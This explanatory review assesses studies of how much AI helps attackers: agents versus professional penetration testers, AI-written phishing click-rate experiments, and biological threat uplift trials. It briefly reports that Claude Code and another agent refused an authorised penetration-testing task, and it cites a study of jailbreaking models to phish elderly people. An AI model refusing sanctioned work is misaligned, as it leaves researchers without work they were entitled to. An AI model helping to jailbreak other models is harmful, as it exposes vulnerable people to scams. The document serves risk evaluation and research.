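Penetration testers break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten of these professionals and several AI agents attack the same university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS.

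Lin and colleagues recruited the professionals through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations, and selected them using self-reported education, certificates and past discoveries. Each received $2,000, regardless of what they found. Participants had access for four days and could work for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

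They scored each finding for severity and technical difficulty. The table gives selected results from the 15 people and agents in the ranking.

| | Rank | Total score | Severity score | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 1 | 111.4 | 44 | 13 of 13 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 95.2 | 54 | 9 of 11 |
| Professional with the highest severity score | 4 | 85.8 | 64 | 13 of 13 |
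| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 53.2 | 29 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex, an OpenAI agent, with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 26 | 4 of 7 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 13 | 25.4 | 13 | 3 of 3 |

The scoring unusually rewarded technical difficulty as well as severity. ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone, although a different professional would have come first.

The professionals' scores varied more than fourfold, so the agent's rank depended heavily on which ten people took part. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. Participants also received a flat fee, so they had little financial reason to keep searching after their first few discoveries, unlike an attacker who expects a large ransom.

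Both sides had advantages that a stricter design would have removed. The top professional had studied the public part of the network before the official start. The researchers used their analysis of how another strong participant had attacked the network to design a second version of ARTEMIS. If that version took part in the ranking, it benefited from a person's experience of the same target.

The results also show that elicitation matters. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals inside ARTEMIS, but only two inside Codex and none inside a third agent, CyAgent. Codex stopped work after less than 20 minutes. Claude Code and another agent refused the task. A study that tested only existing agents would have found AI well behind most professionals.

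Each side was also limited by its tools. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a critical flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. The professionals gave up on an older server when its page would not load in their browsers, but ARTEMIS got into it.

All ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them administrator-level or similar control. The success rate without AI was therefore already 100 percent for an attacker who needs only one way in. On a network this vulnerable, AI could help such an attacker only by making the work faster or cheaper, or by attacking many networks at once.

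Lin and colleagues did not include a conventional scanner in the ranking. The professionals used scanners, so their results represent what skilled people can do with good tools. But several of ARTEMIS's valid findings involved default passwords or services open to anyone, which conventional scanners commonly detect. Running a scanner alone on the same network would have shown how many of the agent's findings needed AI.

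### Was the agent cheaper?

The paper's abstract contrasts $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, only slightly less than a professional on an average US salary.

At those rates, ten hours of the better version of ARTEMIS would cost $590, and it made nine valid findings in that time. Ten hours of a professional's work would cost about $600, and the participants averaged almost seven valid findings each, which gives the agent a modest advantage.

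The comparison depends heavily on the human wage used. Lin and colleagues took the $60 an hour from average salaries, but they paid their own participants the equivalent of $200 an hour for ten hours' work. Even the more expensive version of ARTEMIS cost less than a third of that rate. A salary also leaves out an employer's other costs, such as benefits and equipment.

The agent's cost figure covers only the fees for using the models. It leaves out the labour of building ARTEMIS and checking its false reports, as well as the wages of the researcher who watched every session in case the agent caused damage. A criminal would not need that supervision and could download ARTEMIS, which the researchers have released publicly. The model fees are therefore closer to the true cost for such an attacker than for a company that wants a safe test.

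The test also lacked realistic defences. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. This helped both the professionals and the agents, but a defended network might favour whichever is better at avoiding detection.

### Comparisons with more or better humans

Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, has compared AI with far more people. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5 percent.

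Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that had set up an agent may have been more skilled or more committed. The average across 958 human-only teams can also include many that barely tried. Limiting the comparison to the top 5 percent removes much of this problem, which may be one reason the ratio fell by almost half. The ratio may also have fallen because experts gain less from AI or because the best teams ran out of challenges to solve. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* presents the contest as evidence of how AI-assisted teams compare with existing staff. The 1.7 ratio is more relevant than the 3.2 to that question and to professional attackers.

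Channel Insider also reports that some weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5 percent slower because they got stuck in unproductive loops. RAND's trial, by contrast, found larger gains for novices. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect because it used random assignment, but neither result is firm enough to settle who benefits most.

Researchers can also use the time experts need as a baseline. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80 percent of the time on security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. AISI limited the model to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. The measure helps track progress, but it does not give people and AI an equal budget, because AISI fixed the model's tokens and measured the experts' time.

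The hardest human baseline to beat is the best work anyone has done on the same problem. Epoch AI describes one case from ExploitBench, a test of attacks on web browsers, in which Mythos built an attack that worked more reliably than the best earlier human attempts. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is evidence of uplift even for highly skilled attackers.

### Attributing the Binance theft

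In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Commentators linked the theft to AI almost immediately. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported one expert's warning on October 30, four days before Binance published its first account of the theft.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) described Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as blaming AI for the theft, but quoted a more general remark, "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". That may be true of hacking overall without explaining this theft.

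Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, reached a different conclusion after Binance's account came out. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argued that the only new element was the attackers' use of one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. He said of the other steps that "None of it required a model."

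Segal is in effect using a historical baseline, since attackers had used the other methods before AI could help with them. His argument is a good reason to reject the idea that AI made the theft possible. But AI can still make a step faster, cheaper or more convincing even if the step doesn't require it, and the victim's account may not cover the software the attackers used on their own computers. Segal also has a commercial interest in how people understand the attack, because his company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls.

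Binance's internal tool is harder to classify. If the attackers could have reached the two engineers' computers as easily without it, it gave them no uplift. Otherwise, AI gave them uplift, even though the tool belonged to the victim. The trials by Meta and RAND could not detect this kind of uplift, because only the attackers had AI.

AI companies have more information about attackers who use their models. Anthropic's risk score for these users, ARiES, combines the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. ARiES scores the model's contribution separately, so a large theft by a skilled group does not automatically count as evidence of powerful AI. But a model can contribute a lot and still give little uplift, for example by writing a malicious program for someone who could have downloaded an equivalent one.

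Investigators can compare a theft that involved AI with the same group's earlier thefts, since they cannot rerun it without AI. For each stage, they could report whether the group used AI, whether it had managed that stage before without AI, and how long the stage took each time.

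## Is AI-written phishing compared with skilled human phishing?

AI-written phishing emails got as many clicks as a human expert's in one well-known experiment and fewer than half as many in another. The first experiment used a stronger model and a human baseline that was easier to match. AI has a clearer advantage in cost, because it can tailor a message to each recipient for a few cents.

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or entering a password. Spear phishing emails are tailored to the recipient, for example by mentioning their work.

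### Clicks and what researchers compare them with

Most studies report the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a test email. The link is harmless and usually leads to a page that explains the test.

Researchers compare AI-written emails with three alternatives. The first is a generic email sent to every target, often copied from real spam. It represents an attacker with little skill or little interest in any particular victim. The second is an email written by a human expert. The third is an AI draft that a person has edited. It shows whether human skill still adds anything once an attacker has AI, but it is not a baseline without AI.

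*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested all of these on 112 people recruited around a university. The human-written email followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for manual phishing that one of the researchers had published. Only 77 participants responded to the follow-up, so the researchers also calculated click rates excluding those who seemed inactive.

| Email | Click rate, all recipients | Click rate, active recipients |
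|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Human, using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and the V-Triad combined | 43% | 81% |

The human email clearly beat GPT-4 working alone. It led the combination by 26 points among all recipients but trailed it by 2 among active ones. Heiding and colleagues concluded that the combination did as well as the human method or better, but only the figures for active recipients support this. Those figures are also biased upwards, because everyone who clicked counted as active, while people who read the email and ignored it counted only if they later answered a survey.

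The AI side was also at a disadvantage because GPT-4's email left out the name of the students' university. Small changes to the prompt fixed this for the combined version, so some of the human lead in 2023 came from weak prompting.

### One result, two baselines

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Their tool searched the web for information about each person and had a language model, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write an individual email. They divided 101 participants into four groups. The click counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

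| Email | Clicks | Click rate | AI's lead over this email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 42 points | 4.7 |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| AI edited by a human | 14 of 25 | 56% | −2 points | about 1.0 |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | | |

The paper's abstract describes AI as "350% better than the control group" and on par with human experts. Both comparisons are based on the same 14 clicks. The control-group comparison is relevant to an attacker who would otherwise send spam, and the expert comparison is relevant to one who already has an expert.

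The lead over the generic email is too large to be chance, even in groups this small. Parity with the expert is much less certain. The margin of error on that difference is about 28 points in either direction, so either side could have a large advantage.

The expert baseline was also weaker than its name suggests. The expert wrote one email for the whole group, aimed at them as students and researchers, whereas the AI tailored each message to one person. An expert who had researched each recipient might have done better. But the single email drew as many clicks as the AI's individual ones, so tailoring brought no visible benefit with this audience.

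*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, also disclosed a formatting error that changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients (72 percent) clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38 percent) who got the email as intended. If the error attracted clicks, the AI was ahead of the expert. With so few people, the gap between those two click rates could also be due to chance.

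The generic email was probably a somewhat stronger baseline than real bulk spam. Email services blocked the original text, so the researchers toned it down until it got through, and the final version referred to a seminar.

### Tests in large workplaces

IBM ran a bigger test in 2023 at a healthcare organisation. SecurityWeek reported that 800 employees received an email written by ChatGPT and another 800 received one written by IBM's social engineers, whom clients hire to test whether staff can be tricked. The human email had a click rate of 14 percent and the AI email 11 percent, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

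A difference of 3 points is just within the margin of error for groups of 800. The test also compared only one human email with one AI email, and sending them to more people cannot show whether another pair would have ranked the same way. IBM says two other organisations withdrew after reading both emails because they expected a high success rate, so the result comes only from the one that stayed. IBM also had an interest in showing that phishing is dangerous and that its experts are valuable, because it sells security services and its own staff wrote the human email.

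*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested 9,129 employees of a US university with emails that appeared to come from inside the university. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote the emails from identical instructions for three scenarios. GPT-4's emails did about as well as the professional's overall and significantly better in one scenario.

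The researchers edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. This isolates the quality of the writing but removes choices that an experienced attacker would make differently. A communications professional is also an expert in persuasive writing but not necessarily in deception. The study is evidence that, given a fixed brief, GPT-4 could write as well as a professional.

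The most informative recent comparison is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which included 7,741 employees of a German university. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote individual emails to 100 of them, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The researcher and the AI used the same kind of public information and the same list of invented senders.

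| Email | Clicks | Click rate among delivered emails |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, by the human expert | 24 of 99 | 24.2% |
| Individual, by AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a human | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% |

The expert did more than twice as well as the AI, a difference well beyond chance. For generic emails, it made almost no difference whether an AI wrote them.

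Czybik and colleagues report that people clicked on 10.0 percent of the AI spear-phishing emails sent, which "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. But most people in the generic groups had no public information online, while everyone in the spear-phishing groups did. Among the 547 staff who had public information but received generic emails, 32 clicked, or 5.9 percent. The click rate for the AI's individual emails was about 1.8 times as high. The emails also differed in topic, so this smaller gain may not be due to tailoring alone.

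The comparison with the expert has the opposite bias, because the researchers used only models that run on local computers, with at most 14 billion parameters, to represent an attacker who avoids online services. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than these models did. The best models of late 2026 would probably narrow the gap, and might close it. The human result also depends on a single writer.

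The 2024 and 2026 experiments therefore differ in both the AI models and the human baseline. The first compared a leading model with an expert who wrote one email for everybody, and the second compared small models with an expert who wrote to each person individually. Nobody has yet published a large trial in which a leading model and a skilled human each tailor messages from the same information.

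### Studies with no human-written spear phishing

Czybik and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies of AI phishing and found none that compared AI emails with human-written spear phishing. They did not list the 2024 experiment, whose expert-written email was only partly tailored.

The 2025 study *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* included no human-written emails. Researchers sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, some of whom clicked. This shows that AI can write messages that deceive people in a vulnerable group, but it cannot show uplift, because an old scam email might have deceived as many. The same design can still be used to compare models or identify which recipients most need protection. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also compares AI messages only with each other, evaluating different pretexts in spear phishing.

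*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used real phishing emails from an industry database as its baseline and asked people how suspicious each message seemed. Participants also rated harmless emails, which helps separate suspicion of phishing from suspicion of email in general. The database shows what criminals send, but not what a skilled writer could produce for the same recipient. People who are asked to judge an email may also be more careful than people clearing a full inbox.

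### What a click rate leaves out

A click is only one step in an attack. The email first has to get past the filters, which most of these experiments bypassed. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their messages from filtering. When they tested the filter separately, it caught 1 of 3,949 emails. A better filter could catch more. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated all 51 of the trial's AI-written emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones.

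After clicking, the victim still has to do something useful to the attacker. Bethany and colleagues recorded whether employees went on to enter data, which is closer to real harm than a click is. Click rates also don't show how many recipients report the email, and one early report can let the security team block the rest of the campaign.

The rates do not transfer well between settings. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up to receive marketing emails, so they had reason to expect messages from strangers. Czybik and colleagues had to warn staff that a phishing exercise was coming. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than a comparison of the 54 percent rate in one with the 10 percent rate in the other.

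### Cost per attempt

If AI only matches an expert's click rate, the uplift has to come from cost and scale. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves researching and writing to four people by hand, which took 33 minutes and 37 seconds per message. Checking and correcting an AI message took 2 minutes and 41 seconds. One hour of human labour therefore produces:

- by hand, 60 / 33.6 = 1.8 messages
- with AI and human editing, 60 / 2.7 = 22 messages

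At an equal click rate of 54 percent, an attacker would get about 1 click per hour writing by hand and 12 with AI. The paper's profit table allows 4 minutes and 24 seconds for editing each message, which would reduce the 12 to about 7. Without editing, each message costs about 4 cents and requires no labour.

The researchers estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours, as long as writing about 460 messages by hand. An attacker with fewer targets would save no labour by building it, although current coding agents could probably shorten the work.

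The published profit estimates are less reliable than these times. Heiding and colleagues calculated that, at US wages and with a middling success rate once a recipient clicks, AI phishing earns $66 an hour while expert phishing loses $31. They counted 30 minutes of the expert's time for every recipient, although the expert in the experiment wrote one email for the whole group. If we divide those 30 minutes among the group's 24 recipients, the expert earns about $48 an hour. The researchers rightly point out that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, so the AI's advantage should grow with scale.

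The study also found no credible estimate of how often a click earns the attacker money, so it used rates from legitimate marketing. Moving from the lowest to the highest of those rates changes the AI's result from a loss of $11 an hour to a profit of $310 an hour.

Comparing cost per click avoids that guess. The table below combines click rates and writing costs from Czybik and colleagues with wage figures from Heiding and colleagues and their estimate that each message costs 1 cent to send. It leaves out the cost of building the AI tool.

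| Email | Click rate | Cost per message | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a human, to staff with public information | 4.9% | $0.01 | $0.20 |
| Individual, by AI | 10.4% | $0.04 | $0.38 |
| Individual, by an expert at the global average wage ($2.25 an hour) | 24.2% | $0.27 | $1.12 |
| Individual, by an expert at the average US wage ($34.55 an hour) | 24.2% | $4.04 | $16.67 |

AI-written emails are 3 to 44 times cheaper per click than the expert's, depending on the wage, even though they are less than half as effective. The generic email is cheaper still, so a spammer with an endless supply of addresses gains nothing in cost per click from AI tailoring.

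The gain is largest for an attacker who wants many victims within a limited group. At these rates, an organisation with 4,000 similar employees would produce about 200 clicks from the generic email and 415 from the AI's individual ones. The expert would get about 970, but only after 467 hours of work. An attacker who needs only one way in, like the professional penetration testers, could manage with the generic email. For a single chosen victim, seven minutes of an expert's work gave a better chance of success than the AI did.

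None of these experiments had novices write the emails with and without AI. The generic email is the closest substitute for what a novice would send without AI, so the uplift for the least skilled attackers is still an estimate.

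## What does an internet-only control group measure in biological threat studies?

An internet-only control group shows how much AI adds for someone who works alone with a web browser, but not for someone who can take a course, pay a technician or ask an expert colleague. Results against this baseline vary widely with the task. In two studies published in 2026, AI roughly tripled novices' accuracy on written biology problems but did not help more novices finish a series of laboratory tasks.

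### What the control group can and cannot use

The usual reason for this baseline, given in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), is that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. The treatment group normally gets AI in addition to internet access. If participants had to give up the internet, the result would combine the benefit of AI with the disadvantage of losing the internet.

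In the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the "internet only" control group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Nobody could study the subject at home. Staff taught laboratory safety and basic use of AI, but no biology.

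An internet-only control group has textbooks but no teacher to recommend the right one. It also lacks practical training, paid help and colleagues who might notice a mistake. Real attackers could have some of these, especially if they belong to a group or work in a laboratory.

The people with AI faced the same restrictions, so the comparison was fair, but its result applies only to isolated attackers. Giving both groups a human adviser could reduce the uplift if the adviser answered questions that people would otherwise ask the AI, or increase it if the adviser caught the AI's errors. Researchers do not appear to have tested which effect is larger.

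A cheaper way to cover these alternatives is to ask experts to compare the model's help with them. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 1 meant help comparable to a junior specialist's, 2 meant information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 3 meant help like that of a knowledgeable specialist. The median score was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. These scores are opinions rather than measurements, and one of the experts cautioned that the model may seem most helpful in fields where the user cannot spot its errors.

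### The trials of 2024

The first controlled trials tested planning rather than laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues summarise one by RAND, which randomly assigned 15 teams playing attackers to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts' ratings of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). With only 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

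OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a bigger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

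GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant.

Critics disputed how OpenAI had reached that conclusion. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find at least one difference by chance. With ten independent comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for each of the ten would be 0.5 percent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI's correction was too strict and that the experts' gain in accuracy would have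 been significant without it.

Marcus's objection is reasonable because a strict correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and in a safety test a missed danger may be the worse mistake. But dropping the correction after seeing the results would make a false alarm more likely. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming one main outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues later did. OpenAI itself warned against relying only on statistical significance, which does not show whether a gain is large enough to matter.

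The larger gain among experts is also hard to interpret. OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students' version could refuse. The experts may have gained more because they knew more, because their model lacked safeguards, or both.

### Anthropic's planning trials

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through two contracting firms. Each participant spent up to two days on a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

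In its technical report on the models, Anthropic found that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on average, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The plans written with AI also contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards partly because of this trial. Because the groups were so small, a couple of unusually strong or weak participants could have changed the ratios considerably, so the ratios are better evidence that AI helped than of how much.

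The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, although one of them, OpenAI, had run its own in 2024.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview moved from novices to biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In the main trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The table shows the average number of failures Anthropic reported for each group with AI.

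| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than an internet-only control group, but the control group had only six people. Those with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Chance or the different schedule could explain this gap, so differences of about one failure between these groups mean little.

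Even the best protocol had two critical failures, so none of them would have worked. Anthropic measured a clear uplift in quality, but a pass-or-fail measure would have shown no uplift. Both results are useful because together they show that the model brings people closer to success, although nobody in this trial produced a working protocol.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. This test had no control group, so it did not measure uplift over internet access alone. Every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Mythos Preview therefore did not raise these biologists to the expert baseline.

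Anthropic concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that this is likely but notes that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

### A laboratory trial and a written test

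Two 2026 studies, one in a laboratory and one on written problems, compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet. Both studies mostly used AI models from the first half of 2025, but their main results conflict.

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial for the nonprofit Active Site. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and provided a fully equipped laboratory but no task instructions. Their main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

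The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 novices on eight sets of written questions and computer-based problems. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer programming tasks, each in only one of the two conditions.

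| | Laboratory trial | Written test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main measure | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy across eight sets of problems |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Internet and AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent with AI, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The uplift is large by either measure, but the reported figure of "4.16 times as accurate" is an odds ratio (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

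Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, the novices averaged 41 percent and the experts 31 percent. On a virology test, the scores were 28 and 22 percent. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 33 percent against the novices' 25 percent.

The experts worked under conditions that probably lowered their scores. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as having ample time. If the novices spent longer on each question, part of their lead came from the extra time. The comparison shows that AI can bring a novice's written answers up to the level of an expert working quickly and alone.

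The laboratory result is much less precise. Four of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it (P = 0.759). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates, with AI to without, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

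Other measures in the same trial favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. For growing cells, its success rate was 69 percent, against 55 percent for the control group, and it finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The results for these steps are not independent, because someone who gets ahead early is likely to stay ahead. Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

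A small benefit is therefore the most likely explanation of the laboratory results. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on untrained people, but does not show that the effect was zero.

### Why the two results differ

A floor effect explains much of the uncertainty in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the control group succeeded less often than that. At the control group's observed rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

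Requiring success on all three core tasks lowered the success rate further. In the control group, 55 percent succeeded at growing cells, 18 percent at assembling DNA and 12 percent at producing the virus. If these results had been independent, only about 1 percent would have completed all three tasks. Instead, 6.6 percent did, partly because participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus, and probably also because a few capable people did well at everything. The main result therefore depended heavily on which group those few people were assigned to by chance.

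A low baseline cannot be the whole explanation, because the control group in the written study also scored only about 5 percent. But the researchers had far more chances to see a difference in that study, because each participant could answer many questions, while each person in the laboratory trial counted only once towards the main result.

The tasks also required different abilities. A correct written answer was enough to earn full marks, whereas laboratory participants had to carry out the advice by hand, recognise when something had gone wrong and try again. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show hand movements and what healthy cells look like better than text does.

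Lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials because their orders included those materials, but many had also ordered the wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

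The physical work looks easier when people without a workable plan are excluded. The 12 successes are 21 percent of all 56 people, but 41 percent of the 29 who had a workable plan. Choosing the materials required only analysis on a computer, and the AI models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find more uplift, even if novices are no better at the physical work.

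Participants in both studies also got less out of AI than it could offer. In the laboratory study, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on photographs of their work. In the written study, AI alone often beat novices using AI. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49 percent, almost twice the novices' average. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a co-author of the laboratory trial, points out that such trials measure the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it.

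That combined effect is the right measure for an attacker who has just started using AI, but it understates the uplift for one who has practised for months. In the laboratory trial, though, heavy users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Skill in asking questions and checking answers may matter more than the number of questions asked.

Secret use of AI by the control groups is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 control participants later admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust, telling participants to avoid AI summaries. They monitored use of the study's own AI platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. Any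 such use would mean that the true uplift in the written study was larger than reported.

One set of problems in the written study suggests that the gap arose partly because the internet-only group had so few resources. For a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the main published paper on the subject. The control group then averaged 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent, a difference that was not significant. The researchers think AI would have helped most with searching the literature, which the paper made unnecessary. The evidence is limited because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. But if they are right, a teacher or colleague who could recommend the right paper might remove much of AI's uplift over a search engine.

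### Nobody knew the baseline in advance

The laboratory trial also showed how badly experts can misjudge what people achieve without AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
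|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists expected almost five times as many people in the control group to succeed as actually did. With only 17 of them, their median forecast is uncertain, but the error matters because companies often ask such experts to judge how much a model adds. Someone who overestimates what novices can do without AI will tend to underestimate the uplift from any given level of success with AI. Most forecasters also erred in the other direction, expecting AI to help much more than it did.

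Hong and colleagues had also misjudged individual tasks. They expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group succeeded. METR's article describes the measured baseline as one of the trial's main benefits, because later trials can use it to interpret their own results.

### When the control group succeeds

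A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with the o1 model.

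On the first attempt, one of the five people in the control group and three of the five in the AI group completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the control group and four in the AI group. With three of five succeeding without AI, the AI group's success rate could have been at most 1.67 times the control group's, which is a ceiling effect. The groups were also too small to distinguish either gap from chance.

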